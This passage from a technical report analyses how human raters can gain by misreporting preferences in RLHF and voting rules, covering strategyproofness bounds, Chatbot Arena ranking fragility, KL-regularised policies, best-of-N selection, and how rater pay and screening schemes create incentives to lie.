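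### Rules with faster rates

Better rules can lower the constant multiplying 1/√k. For three candidates, Carroll analyses a "pair-or-plurality" rule, which ignores a candidate with very few first-place votes and holds a majority vote between the other two. If all three have enough support, it scores them almost as plurality does. Its susceptibility is at most about 0.49/√k for large pools, compared with 0.80/√k for plurality.

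Leung and colleagues get an exponential rate by restricting what voters can believe. They call a belief coarse if its probabilities are multiples of some fixed step, such as 1%. Their rule declares a winner if one candidate leads by a margin of roughly √k first places. Otherwise, it drops every candidate who trails the leader by more than that margin, recounts the first places among the rest, and repeats. Under a coarse belief, a candidate's expected share of the vote either equals the leader's or falls short by at least one step. The number of votes in one step grows in proportion to k, so it soon exceeds the margin. A single voter then has only an exponentially small chance of deciding who drops out. A voter whose favorite is hopeless has no reason to abandon that candidate, because an honest vote passes to the voter's next choice after the elimination.

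The rule's protection requires a pool that is large relative to how fine-grained the beliefs are, and it does not extend to beliefs tuned to the pool's size, like the one behind the minimax result. The rule also works on rankings and needs a recount after each elimination, which a single fitted reward function does not provide.

If voters may hold any belief of the independent kind, there is a limit to how fast the gain can fall. Leung and colleagues describe Andrew McLennan's theorem about rules with at least three candidates that treat all voters alike and never choose a candidate whom everyone ranks below the same other candidate. Such a rule can be strategyproof on average for every belief of this kind only if it picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. Carroll proved a variant for rules without randomness, which holds even if the rule allows gains that shrink faster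 than k^(−3/2). This leaves a gap between Carroll's k^(−3/2) threshold and the 1/√k gain under plurality and pair-or-plurality.

### Manipulable profiles under random votes

Carroll measures how much a voter can gain by lying. Another line of work counts how often a profitable lie exists, starting from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s. The theorem covers any rule that uses no randomness, can elect at least three alternatives, and does not simply follow one voter. Under any such rule, some voter can gain by lying at some profile, which is a complete list of everyone's rankings. The theorem does not establish whether such profiles are common or rare.

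The quantitative versions assume that every profile is equally likely, so each voter's ranking is a random shuffle of the alternatives. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) pick a random profile of k voters, a random voter and a random replacement for that voter's ranking. Suppose that making the rule a dictatorship would require changing its choice on at least a fraction ε of profiles. If the rule treats the three alternatives symmetrically, the replacement is a profitable lie with probability at least a constant times ε²/k. Without symmetry, they prove a weaker bound proportional to ε⁶/k, with an extremely small constant, and the rule must also differ on at least a fraction ε of profiles from every rule that only ever chooses between two alternatives.

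The proof first shows that if profitable lies are rare, the rule's choice between two alternatives depends very little on how voters rank the third. From such a rule, one can build a method of ranking all three alternatives that almost never produces a cycle, in which society prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. By a quantitative form of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a method with so few cycles must be close to a dictatorship or close to always putting one particular alternative at the top or the bottom.

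Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel prove in *The Geometry of Manipulation* that, with four or more alternatives, any symmetric rule is manipulable on at least a fraction ε²/(2k³q⁶(q!)²) of profiles, where k is the number of voters, q is the number of alternatives and ε is the rule's distance from the nearest dictatorship. A second bound, ε²/(10⁴k³q³⁰), is stronger when there are many alternatives. With 100 voters, four alternatives and ε = 0.5, the stronger bound guarantees only about 5 manipulable profiles in 100 trillion.

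The theorems limit how rare manipulation can become, but they do not show that it is common. When votes are uniformly random, the share of manipulable profiles under any sensible symmetric rule can fall no faster than a power of k, so it cannot decline exponentially. Isaksson and colleagues point out that some decline is unavoidable, since plurality is manipulable only near ties, which become rarer as the pool grows. Friedgut and colleagues put plurality's share at no more than order 1/√k. They also describe a result by Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer that a random lie succeeds with probability of at least order 1/k for a class of rules that includes the Borda count.

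Uniformly random votes make all alternatives equally popular on average, as in the evenly split case. Friedgut and colleagues note that no such lower bound could hold for every distribution of votes, because some distributions put all their weight on profiles that no one can manipulate. A strong and stable lean comes close to such a distribution, so the exponential rate for a known lean does not contradict the theorems. The count of manipulable profiles is also an ex post measure, and it includes profiles where the gain is tiny.

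### Margins in real preference data

All three rates depend on how close contests are, and data on human preferences can show whether near-ties occur in practice. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where users write a prompt, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the language models by their fitted scores. Huang and colleagues asked how few votes would have to be removed to change the top-ranked language model.

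Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, the method uses a first-order approximation to estimate how much each vote contributes to the score gap between two models. It removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, refits the Bradley-Terry model exactly without them, and checks whether the order has changed. It starts with the pairs of models whose scores are closest and stops at the first reversal. Any reversal it reports is genuine because the refit is exact, but it may miss some.

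Removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena changed the top model. That would be one or two votes in a dataset of about 50,000, the size Huang and colleagues used to time their method. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller benchmark with expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were notably harder to overturn. Rankings based on human votes were not systematically more or less fragile than those based on language models' judgments.

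This is closer than even an evenly split pool would usually produce. If 50,000 raters each voted at random for one of two equally good answers, the final margin would be two votes or fewer only about 1% of the time. The difference arises partly because each vote compares only two of the many models on the site, so far fewer than 50,000 votes bear directly on the gap between the top two. The method also searches for the most influential votes after all of them are in, so it measures whether votes could be pivotal ex post. A voter without that information would have a much smaller chance of being pivotal.

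Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one rater has too little influence to change the outcome. Reversing a vote moves the fitted scores roughly twice as far as removing it, so one well-placed false vote could have about the same effect as removing two votes. The rater would need to know which comparison to target, but some of that information is available on a site that collects votes continuously and publishes its rankings.

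Close contests are also most likely at the top of a leaderboard, because the best few of many competitors tend to have similar scores. Similarly, training a policy to find the response with the highest reward involves selecting among many candidates, and the best of them will often have nearly equal rewards. Two responses to an ordinary prompt need not be so evenly matched, so near-ties may be more common in the selections made during training than in the pairs that raters judge.

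## Guarantees that hold whatever the other raters report

The rates above are averages over what the other raters might report. If raters can see earlier scores or guess them well, a developer needs a bound on the gain from lying that holds for every possible set of reports. The sum rule has no useful bound of this kind at any pool size, but a policy that shifts gradually from one response to the other does.

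### Ties under a hard choice

As in the earlier case of a nearly indifferent pool, a rater at 0.5 gains 0.5 by reporting 1 whenever the other reports sum to −0.75, because the total rises from −0.25 to 0.25. Pools with strong preferences can also reach that sum if thousands of reports almost cancel out. In a pool of 10,000, the lie moves the average report by only 0.00005, yet the model switches from never giving a to always giving it. Similarly, a rater at 0.9 gains 0.9 by reporting 1 when the others sum to between −1 and −0.9. Over all raters, the worst-case gain can be arbitrarily close to 1, so adding raters does not lower the rule's epsilon.

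Choosing a different deterministic rule does not help if there are three or more responses. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, point out that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out even approximately strategyproof deterministic rules, except dictatorships. A voter who can gain by lying may value the outcome of honest voting at 0 and the outcome of the lie at 1, so the gain can be as large as the whole utility scale.

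With two responses, majority vote is a partial exception. Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three* that with two candidates, every deterministic rule that never does unboundedly worse than the best choice has a profile where how far the outcome moves when one voter drops out does not shrink as the pool grows. Majority vote is one of these rules, but it is still strategyproof. A hard choice can be manipulated when one rater has a large influence and the rule also responds to how strongly raters say they feel.

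A rater's exaggeration can flip the sum rule's choice only if the honest total is within 1 of zero, so it lowers the average welfare of the k raters by less than 1/k (0.25/k in the example above). This seems to conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues' claim that a single strategic rater can make the averaging rule almost arbitrarily bad.

### One rater against many mild ones

Their example, introduced earlier, has one rater who exploits a feature that nobody values. Each response has three features: clarity, humour and rhyme. Feature vectors have length at most L, and raters' weight vectors have length at most B. Rater 1 cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. The other k − 1 raters care only about clarity, each with a weight of B/(k − 1). Response a has clarity √(L² − 2ε²) and nothing else. Response b has a tiny amount of humour, ε, and rhyme √(L² − ε²). Rater 1 reports caring only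 about rhyme, with the maximum weight B.

The table gives the totals for B = 1, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and 101 raters, so each of the other 100 raters has a weight of 0.01.

| Reward summed over raters | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| The other 100 raters | 0.990 | 0 |
| Rater 1, true | 0 | 0.100 |
| Rater 1, reported | 0 | 0.995 |
| Total if everyone is honest | 0.990 | 0.100 |
| Total after the misreport | 0.990 | 0.995 |

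The rule switches to b by a margin of 0.005. Rater 1 gains 0.1, and the other raters lose everything they had.

This works at every k only because the weights B/(k − 1) shrink as the pool grows. If each of the other raters had a fixed weight c instead, rater 1 could outweigh only about B/c of them. It would take slightly more than 100 other raters at 1% of the maximum strength, or two at full strength, to outweigh rater 1.

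How much the lie lowers welfare depends on how welfare is measured. Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as the average utility over the k raters, but the proof in the preprint gives the optimal welfare as B√(L² − 2ε²), which is the sum. Under their definition the optimum is 1/k of that, so the lie lowers welfare by about BL/k. In the numerical example, average welfare falls from 0.0098 to 0.00099. More generally, if each rater's reward for any response lies between −BL and BL, one false report changes a response's average reward by at most 2BL/k, so the average reward of the response the rule chooses is at most 4BL/k below the best.

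The result does hold as a ratio. After the lie, the pool gets about ε/(BL) of the best achievable welfare, which can be arbitrarily close to zero at any k. The abstract of the NeurIPS version repeats that a single strategic rater can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment". That is true of the ratio on questions where everyone else is nearly indifferent, but it does not mean that one rater can impose a large average loss on a large pool.

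### A gradual policy

The jump at a tie disappears if the policy's probabilities change smoothly with the reports. Let the policy give response a with probability

P(a) = sigmoid(β × average report), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The trained policy from the start of this report has this form if the old model gave the two responses equally often. Some papers define beta as the reciprocal of the beta used here, so their formulas divide by beta where these multiply by it.

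A rater whose true preference for a is t gets utility t × P(a). The strongest lie raises the rater's report from t to 1 and the average by (1 − t)/k. The sigmoid is never steeper than 1/4, so P(a) rises by at most β(1 − t)/(4k). The gain is therefore at most

t × (1 − t) × β / (4k) ≤ 0.0625 × β/k,

with the largest value at t = 0.5. Nothing in this derivation depends on the other raters' reports, so it gives an epsilon for every pool size. With 100 raters and a beta of 10, the bound is 0.00625. The others' reports that were worst under the hard choice, with a sum of −0.75, are also the worst here, but the gain is now 0.00625 instead of 0.5.

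The drawback is that the policy sometimes gives the response the pool likes less. If the average report is m, the better response is worth |m| more on average, and the policy gives the other one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β|m|)). The expected loss is therefore |m| / (1 + exp(β|m|)), which peaks at about 0.28/β, when β|m| is about 1.28. Some loss remains even when the pool has a clear preference. With an average report of 0.3 and β = 10, the policy gives the worse response about 5% of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.014.

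A sharper policy (larger β) loses less welfare but gives each rater more influence, so tightening one bound loosens the other. Both bounds go to zero if β grows with the pool but more slowly than k. With β = √k, a rater gains at most 0.0625/√k by misreporting, and the welfare loss is at most 0.28/√k.

| Raters (k) | Beta | Largest gain from lying, gradual policy | Largest welfare loss, gradual policy | Average gain from lying, hard choice, evenly split pool |
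|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.028 | 0.12 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0063 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.00063 | 0.0028 | 0.0020 |

*The last column is for a rater at 0.5 when the standard deviation of the other reports is 0.5.*

At these settings, the most a rater can gain by lying under the gradual policy is less than the average gain under the hard choice in an evenly split pool. But an exaggeration under the gradual policy always moves the probability a little in the liar's favour, unless the rater is already at the end of the scale, while under the hard choice it usually changes nothing. The bound does not settle whether raters act on such small, certain gains, or what happens if all of them do.

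### Many responses and KL-regularised training

The same bound holds when the policy chooses among any number of responses. RLHF usually penalizes moving away from the old model using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training with this penalty produces the exponential formula given earlier. Suppose the reward is the plain average of k raters' reported rewards, each between 0 and 1.

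Let u be a rater's true reward function and l the false one, and suppose the report moves steadily from u to l. Under the exponential formula, the rater's expected utility changes at a rate of (β/k) × Cov(u, l − u), where Cov is the covariance under the policy at that moment. Let s be the standard deviation of u under that policy. Since l lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most 1/2, so Cov(u, l) is at most s/2, while Cov(u, u) is s². The rate is therefore at most (β/k) × (s/2 − s²), which never exceeds β/(16k). Over the whole move from u to l, the rater gains at most 0.0625 × β/k, the same as with two responses. This bound does not depend on the number of responses or on the old model's probabilities.

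The welfare loss does depend on the old model. Suppose the old model gave responses of at least a certain quality with probability p. Restricting it to those responses gives a policy whose KL divergence from the old model is log(1/p). The trained policy scores at least as high as this restricted policy on the training objective, so its average reward falls short of that quality by at most log(1/p)/β. For responses that the old model gave one time in a thousand, the shortfall is at most 6.9/β, or 0.069 when β is 100. A language model's best responses may have been far rarer than that, so a developer may need a large β to reach them, and the pool must be larger still to keep a rater's gain from misreporting small.

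Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, start from the same exponential formula and prove that if one person's data can change any response's reward by at most Δ, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2βΔ). With a plain average of k raters' rewards, each between 0 and 1, Δ is 1/k. The paper is about differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a system's output and rests on the same stability property.

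Real pipelines fit a reward model to pooled comparisons, and there Δ is harder to control. Zhang and colleagues analyse a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward is linear in d features. When one label flips, the logarithm of any response's probability changes by at most

(2 + 2 × exp(2B)) × c × d × β / N,

where N is the total number of labels, B limits the size of the fitted weights, and c is larger when the compared pairs cover some directions in the feature space poorly. A rater who supplies n of the N = k × n labels can flip all of them. Multiplying by n cancels the number of comparisons per rater and leaves (2 + 2 × exp(2B)) × c × d × β / k. With B = 1, c = 1, 100 features and a beta of 1, this is about 1,700/k. It says almost nothing about a pool of 1,000 raters, but limits the change to under 2% in a pool of 100,000. The 1/k rate therefore survives the fitting step, with a constant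 that may be too large to reassure anyone.

The constant is much smaller for the rater's average utility over all prompts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pooled reward model used at a beta of 1 affects every rater's utility exactly as a lottery would. For each pair of responses, the lottery draws one of the people who label that pair and follows their label. The result assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features and that the mix of pairs is the same in use as in training. It holds because fitting the Bradley-Terry model matches its predicted win rates to the label frequencies along every feature.

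Under such a lottery, a lie matters only if the mechanism draws the liar, which happens with probability 1/k when everyone labels equally. An honest rater who prefers a response by a reward gap of t labels it the loser with probability 1 / (1 + exp(t)). Always naming the favourite raises the rater's expected reward on that pair by t / (1 + exp(t)) × 1/k, which is at most 0.28/k. This bound is a deduction from their result, and it covers lies about individual labels as well as false reward functions. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the limiting case in which honest raters never label their favourite the loser, so honesty is exactly optimal and pooled RLHF is strategyproof.

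This protection reduces welfare, because a lottery over raters ignores how strongly each one feels. In the worst case, it achieves an arbitrarily small share of the optimal welfare. The proof uses a case where a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak opposite one. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four datasets of human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, the last with 2,387 annotators. In these datasets, the strategyproof lottery lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

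### When the guarantee fails

For a gradual policy built on average reports, the guarantee has three requirements.

- Reports must have a fixed limit, since a rater who may claim a preference of any size can move the average as far as they like.
- Raters must count equally. A rater with a larger share of the weight has a proportionally larger bound, so a tenth of the total weight at a beta of 10 allows a gain of up to 0.0625 in a pool of any size.
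- Beta must be small compared with k. At a beta of 50, the bound is 0.031 for 100 raters, but for five raters it is 0.625, more than a rater at 0.5 could gain under the hard choice.

The guarantee also requires training to come close to the formula. Zhang and colleagues note that the exact optimum is hard to compute when the set of possible responses is huge. If training only gets each response's probability to within about 1% of its optimal value, one rater's data may change that probability by about 2% more than Zhang and colleagues' bound allows. This error does not shrink as the pool grows, so beyond some size, adding raters no longer improves the guarantee.

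Heavy optimisation removes the protection by raising beta. A developer has a good reason to raise it, because welfare is highest in the limit of a hard choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model reaches that limit only if its parameters grow without bound, and that the scale needed for a given accuracy rises as the closest contests get closer. A pooled reward model used at a high beta also loses the lottery's protection. If 51% of labels favour option a on a pair that the model fits exactly, it gives option a 51% of the time at a beta of 1 and about 88% of the time at a beta of 50. In a pool of 100 raters with one label each, one rater's label accounts for one percentage point.

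Best-of-N sampling brings the hard choice back even if the policy itself is gradual. It draws N responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward. In the running example, suppose the pool is large and nearly tied, so that the policy gives a and b about equally often. If the average report is just below zero, the system returns a only when all N draws are a, which has probability 1/2^N. If it is just above zero, the system returns a unless all N draws are b. A rater at 0.5 who moves the average from just below zero to just above it raises the probability of a by 1 − 2/2^N and gains half of that. The gain is zero with one draw, 0.44 with four and almost 0.5 with sixteen, whatever the pool size.

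This is the worst case, in which every draw is one of two nearly tied responses. Real draws usually differ more. If the rewards of N responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top two lie within 1/k of each other with probability of about N/k, and a rater can profitably change the winner only when they are that close. For 16 draws and 1,000 raters, this is 1.6% of prompts. So when responses vary, one rater may have little influence on the selection in most cases, but the guarantee no longer holds for every possible set of reports. A developer who relies on the guarantee should therefore apply it to the deployed system, including any selection step after training.

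### Randomised versions of any voting rule

Birrell and Pass show that this kind of smoothing works for voting rules in general, where people submit rankings and no average reward exists. For any deterministic rule, there is a randomised rule that stays close to it and is epsilon-strategyproof, provided the pool is large enough for the chosen epsilon.

A candidate's distance from winning is the number of voters who would have to change their ballots for the original rule to elect that candidate, so the actual winner is at distance zero. The randomised rule gives each candidate a weight that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed step ξ for each unit of distance, down to a minimum of 0, and then draws a winner in proportion to the weights. Changing one ballot changes each distance by at most one, and so each weight by at most ξ. With M candidates and ξ = ε / (M(M + 1 + ε)), no candidate's probability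 changes by more than ε/M, so no voter can gain more than ε by lying. The randomised rule never elects a candidate whose distance is more than 1/ξ.

For 100 million voters, three candidates and an epsilon of 0.001, that distance is about 12,000 votes. Birrell and Pass round it up to 12,500 and conclude that the randomised rule always returns the ordinary winner if the margin is at least that large. But under plurality, changing one ballot can cut a lead by two votes, so the margin has to be about 24,000. Either margin is less than 0.03% of the vote.

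Rater pools are much smaller, and the randomised rule performs poorly on them. With three responses and an epsilon of 0.01, the distance is about 1,200 raters. If a pool of 1,000 raters all put the same response first, the others would be about 500 altered votes away from winning, and the rule would pick the unanimous favourite 46% of the time. Birrell and Pass also give a second version, whose weights fall exponentially with distance, much as a KL-regularised policy's probabilities fall with reward. It would pick the favourite about 86% of the time. The gradual policy over average reports does far better on the same question. An epsilon of 0.01 allows it a beta of 160, at which it would almost never miss a unanimous and strong favourite. This is possible because a rater with a strong preference has little room to exaggerate, whereas the construction for arbitrary rules has to cover every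 possible change of ballot.

Birrell and Pass also claim that if epsilon is below 1/(kM³) for k voters, only trivial rules are epsilon-strategyproof. Trivial rules are random mixtures of rules that depend on only one voter and rules that can only elect one of two fixed candidates. Their proof modifies a rule by adding a small chance of following a random voter's ranking, which penalises lying enough to make honesty exactly optimal. It then applies Allan Gibbard's 1977 theorem on randomised voting. But they check the penalty only for voters whose utilities fall in equal steps down the ranking, while Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be optimal for all utilities.

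The claim is too strong. One counterexample is a rule that follows a randomly chosen voter's first choice with probability 1 − ε and holds a plurality vote with probability ε. Voters can't gain by lying when the rule follows a random voter, so no lie gains more than ε, however small ε is. The rule always elects a candidate whom all voters rank first, so it can't be a mixture that includes rules limited to two candidates. It also can't be a mixture of one-voter rules, because a ballot's effect on the plurality vote depends on the other ballots.

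That rule approximates plurality poorly, though, and a different argument gives a limit of order 1/k for rules that approximate it well. Suppose a randomised rule only ever elects candidates who are fewer than 5% of the votes away from winning under plurality. If 40% of voters put c first, 30% rank a, b, c, and 30% rank b, a, c, the rule must elect c. Now suppose the voters who put b first swap a and b, one at a time. Once they have all done so, a leads c by 60% to 40%, and the rule must elect a. Each of these voters might value a and b equally at 1 and c at 0, so if a swap lowered c's chance by more than ε, that voter would gain more than ε by misreporting. The chance falls from 1 to 0 over 0.3k swaps, so ε must be at least 1/(0.3k), or about 3.3/k. For the same 5% tolerance, the first construction by Birrell and Pass needs an ε of about 240/k, which is the same rate with a much larger constant.

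Some uncertainty near ties is unavoidable even in a very large pool. Birrell and Pass prove that if a nearly strategyproof rule returns the original rule's winner with high enough probability on every profile, the original rule must be a dictatorship. With three candidates and an epsilon of 0.05, the threshold is 70%, regardless of the number of voters. When the contest is as close as possible, their construction guarantees the original winner only about a third of the time. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar limit for rules that add randomness to protect voters' privacy. Private versions of plurality, single transferable vote and other common rules reliably return the ordinary winner only when the winning margin is nontrivial.

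## Shared models and personal stakes under strategyproofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish prove that a rule is strategyproof in the large (the interim guarantee defined earlier) if nobody would prefer someone else's outcome. When every rater gets the same model, that condition holds automatically, so having the property is almost no evidence that the pooling rule is good. The property becomes informative when raters also have a personal stake, such as a bonus or a personalised model.

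### Envy and influence

Azevedo and Budish call a rule envy-free if, whatever everyone reports, no participant prefers another participant's outcome to their own. They prove that an envy-free rule is strategyproof in the large if it is also anonymous, meaning that it treats participants alike apart from their reports. For every full-support distribution of reports and every ε > 0, there is a constant C such that no lie gains more than C × k^(−1/2 + ε) on average. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, this bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/√k.

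In the proof, Azevedo and Budish (2018), in *Appendix to "Strategy-Proofness in the Large"*, compare a person who truly prefers t and reports it with the same person reporting t′. A tally records how many of the k participants made each report. The gain from the lie is the sum of two terms:

- **Envy:** how much the person would prefer the outcome of those who reported t′ to the outcome of those who reported t, with the tally held fixed and averaged over the tallies that can arise.
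- **Influence:** how much the person gains because their false report makes some tallies more likely and others less likely.

Under an envy-free rule, the envy term cannot be positive unless nobody else reports t′, which leaves no outcome to compare. The chance that nobody else does falls exponentially as the pool grows.

To bound the influence term, the proof divides the probability of a tally under the lie by its probability under honesty. This ratio equals

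(actual share reporting t′ / expected share) ÷ (actual share reporting t / expected share).

In a large pool, actual shares are close to expected shares, so the ratio is close to 1 and the lie barely changes the odds of any tally. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the actual shares differ from the expected shares by much more than 1/√k, which gives the rate.

For example, suppose 100 other raters each report a or b with equal probability. Reporting a instead of b raises the tally for a by one. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, this can gain the rater at most 0.08, the chance that the other 100 reports split evenly. This is the same pivot probability as before, but it now limits the gain under any anonymous rule with a shared outcome.

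The constant C depends on how common the two reports are. If their expected shares are p and q, the maximum value of influence is about 0.4 × √((1/p + 1/q)/k), by a normal approximation. For 10,000 raters, this is 0.008 when p and q are both one half, but 0.056 when each is 1%. If the shares shrink as 1/√k, as in Carroll's construction for minimax, this maximum falls only as k^(−1/4), the rate he found. Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that their rates are seldom enough to determine how large a pool must be.

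### Why every shared model passes

If a developer trains one model for everybody, all raters receive the same policy. A rater may dislike it, but nobody else has a better one to envy, so the envy term is zero, leaving only the influence term. Every anonymous rule for pooling reports into one model is therefore strategyproof in the large, provided that raters choose from a finite list of reports. This is a deduction from Azevedo and Budish's theorem; they do not discuss shared models of this kind.

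The deduction applies even to very bad rules. Suppose a developer reverses the sum rule by mistake, so that the model picks the response with the lower total. A rater at 0.5 who prefers a should then report −1. In an evenly split pool of 10,000 with a standard deviation of 0.5, this lie gains the rater about 0.006 on average, three times the gain from exaggerating under the correct rule. But the gain still falls as 1/√k, so the reversed rule is also strategyproof in the large.

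A stranger rule picks a if an even number of raters prefer it, and b otherwise. Any rater can always change the choice by changing their report. But in a large pool an even total is about as likely as an odd one, so a rater who does not know the total cannot tell which report would help. This rule is therefore also strategyproof in the large, although its choice does not reflect what raters want.

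Jackson and Kremer (2003) made a similar observation earlier about public goods, which everyone consumes together. In *Envy-Freeness and Implementation in Large Economies*, they consider a yes-or-no decision that affects everybody, such as whether to pass a law, with no payments. Any rule for such a decision is "necessarily envy-free", they write, but no mechanism can implement the rule that maximises total utility, because people will exaggerate their preferences.

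This is consistent with the theorem because Jackson and Kremer use a stricter standard. They allow a mechanism to approximate the desired outcome but require honesty to be exactly optimal. A rater at 0.1 and a rater at 1 both want *a* to be as likely as possible. If honesty is optimal for both, their reports must give *a* the same chance of winning, so the mechanism cannot respond to how strongly they feel. Azevedo and Budish tolerate any gain from misreporting that vanishes as the pool grows, and the sum rule meets that weaker standard.

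Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, also find that a mechanism can implement the best rule for providing a public good in a large economy, because no single person affects the outcome. They add that groups acting together can prevent this.

### A bonus for agreeing with the majority

Raters are usually paid, and their pay is not shared. Suppose the developer takes a majority vote between a and b and gives a bonus to each rater who voted for the winner. Majority vote is strategyproof without the bonus, but the bonus means that a rater in the minority can gain by lying, and this gain does not shrink as the pool grows.

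Suppose raters know that 60% of people prefer a, and one rater prefers b. In a pool of five, an honest vote earns this rater the bonus 52% of the time and a vote for a earns it 82% of the time, so lying raises the rater's expected payment by 0.30 of the bonus. In a pool of 101, the chances are 2.7% for an honest vote and 98.3% for a vote for a, so the gain is 0.96 of the bonus. In a pool of 10,001, the gain is essentially the whole bonus. All figures in this example are calculated for an invented case.

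In the terms of the proof, minority raters envy the majority's bonus. Each rater's influence on the vote vanishes as the pool grows, so the average gain from lying approaches the average envy. Adding raters strengthens the incentive to lie because the outcome of the vote becomes easier to predict.

Adding raters also weakens the incentive to be honest, because each vote is less likely to decide what the model does. Suppose the rater prefers b by 0.5. With 10,001 raters and opinion evenly split, one vote decides the outcome with probability 0.008, so voting for the wrong response lowers the rater's expected utility by about 0.004. No other belief about the split makes this loss larger. A bonus worth 0.01 on the same scale is more than twice the loss.

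The bonus can outweigh a rater's influence over the model only if the rater can guess which vote will earn it. If opinion is exactly split, the rater cannot predict the majority, and honesty remains best. But lying becomes the better choice once the expected share of raters who prefer a passes roughly 50.2%. At 50.5%, voting for a raises the chance of the bonus from 16% to 84%, a gain of about 0.007, compared with a loss of about 0.002 in influence over the model.

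If the bonus depends on agreeing with a supervisor whose opinion the rater knows, the rater benefits from lying even with an exact split, gaining 0.01 and giving up 0.004. With the same bonus and preference, lying would benefit the rater in any pool of more than about 1,600 raters.

Jackson and Kremer describe the same problem in paying for public goods. In a large economy, a person's report of how much they value a project is unlikely to affect whether it goes ahead, so people think mainly about how the report affects their share of the cost. They prove that a truthful mechanism can approximate an outcome in large economies only if envy vanishes as the economy grows. If people differ only in how much they privately value the project, everyone must pay the same share. If nobody can be made worse off by taking part and there is no outside money, the project is never built in the limit.

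Applied to raters, the result means that no scheme can pay people according to how popular their honest opinion is and still keep them honest, unless it exploits differences in their beliefs about that popularity. Such differences arise because people who prefer a tend to estimate its popularity as higher than people who prefer b do. Jackson and Kremer exclude schemes that exploit these differences by requiring honesty to remain optimal for a person who learns how opinion leans. They regard the schemes as too sensitive to exactly what each person believes.

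### How developers pay and screen raters

Developers have good reasons to tie pay to a measure of label quality. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite estimates that more than 20% of labels are noisy in many preference datasets. They treat the problem as one of effort, in which a careful rater labels a pair according to a real preference and a careless one labels at random. The company cannot see how careful a rater is, so it inspects a sample of labels and pays accordingly. Liu and colleagues note that preference labels usually have no correct answer to check against, because raters may legitimately disagree.

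The methods they review create different incentives to misreport a preference.

- Expert checks compare a rater's labels with an expert's. If pay depends on the match, a rater who disagrees with the expert is in the same position as the rater with the known supervisor.
- Agreement between raters is the majority bonus in another form, and it penalises minority opinions most reliably in large pools.
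- Tasks with known answers are safe if the answers really are beyond dispute, such as which of two sums is correct. A contested question with an official answer has the same effect as an expert check.
- Self-consistency, the method that Liu and colleagues favour, compares a rater with themselves. It does not penalise unpopular opinions, but it does reward certainty.

Rewarding self-consistency favours certainty when raters judge the same pair more than once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest rater who prefers a by a reward gap of 1 picks it 73% of the time, so two independent judgments agree only about 61% of the time. Always picking a raises agreement to 100%. A rater with a mild preference therefore gains by acting as though it were strong, at any pool size. A rater who always picks the longer response would also be perfectly consistent, with hardly any effort. Both points are inferences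 from the method, and Liu and colleagues did not observe either behaviour.

Liu and colleagues then ask how pay should depend on the inspections. A binary contract has two levels of pay, such as a wage with or without a bonus. A linear contract pays in proportion to the average measured quality. Both leave the company worse off than if it could see quality directly, but the shortfall shrinks as the company inspects more labels. Quadrupling the inspections cuts the shortfall to about a quarter under a linear contract and to slightly under half under a binary one. No other contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

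This analysis concerns raters who would rather save effort. Liu and colleagues contrast them with the raters in earlier work by Hao and Duan, who misreport to pull the result towards their own interests. A contract that motivates careful work may therefore do nothing to discourage a careful rater from lying, and if raters are checked for agreement, a larger bonus gives them a stronger reason to conform.

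Some developers collect labels from unpaid users. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies the comparison mode in ChatGPT, where a user occasionally sees two responses to their own prompt and picks one. These users know what they wanted from the prompt but have no incentive to choose carefully. The company cannot give them test questions or ask them to label the same pair again.

Cai and Li's solution is to generate the two responses with models of different strength. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model more often, while a careless one should pick each about half the time. If the stronger model wins with a fraction μ of the whole population, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

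1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

The method estimates each user's attentiveness η from their history and keeps only the labels of attentive users. With μ = 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 55% of the time appears to have η = 0.25.

That user may instead be fully attentive but have unusual taste. Cai and Li give a related example, in which μ = 0.6 with full attentiveness produces the same labels as μ = 1 with an attentiveness of 0.2. To separate the two cases, their main analysis assumes that μ is known and the same for every user. They suggest grouping users or taking prompts into account where that assumption is unrealistic.

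The filter involves no personal payment, and everyone still shares one model. If the filter treats all users alike, it satisfies strategyproofness in the large no matter how many sincere but unusual users it removes. A user who understood the filter could also keep their influence by choosing the stronger model on prompts they do not care about.

### Personalised and clustered models

A personalised model is also a private outcome, and whether it creates envy depends on how the developer builds it. If each rater's model follows only that rater's reports, honest raters get what they asked for and envy no one. But each rater usually supplies few labels, so a developer may combine them with the pool's average.

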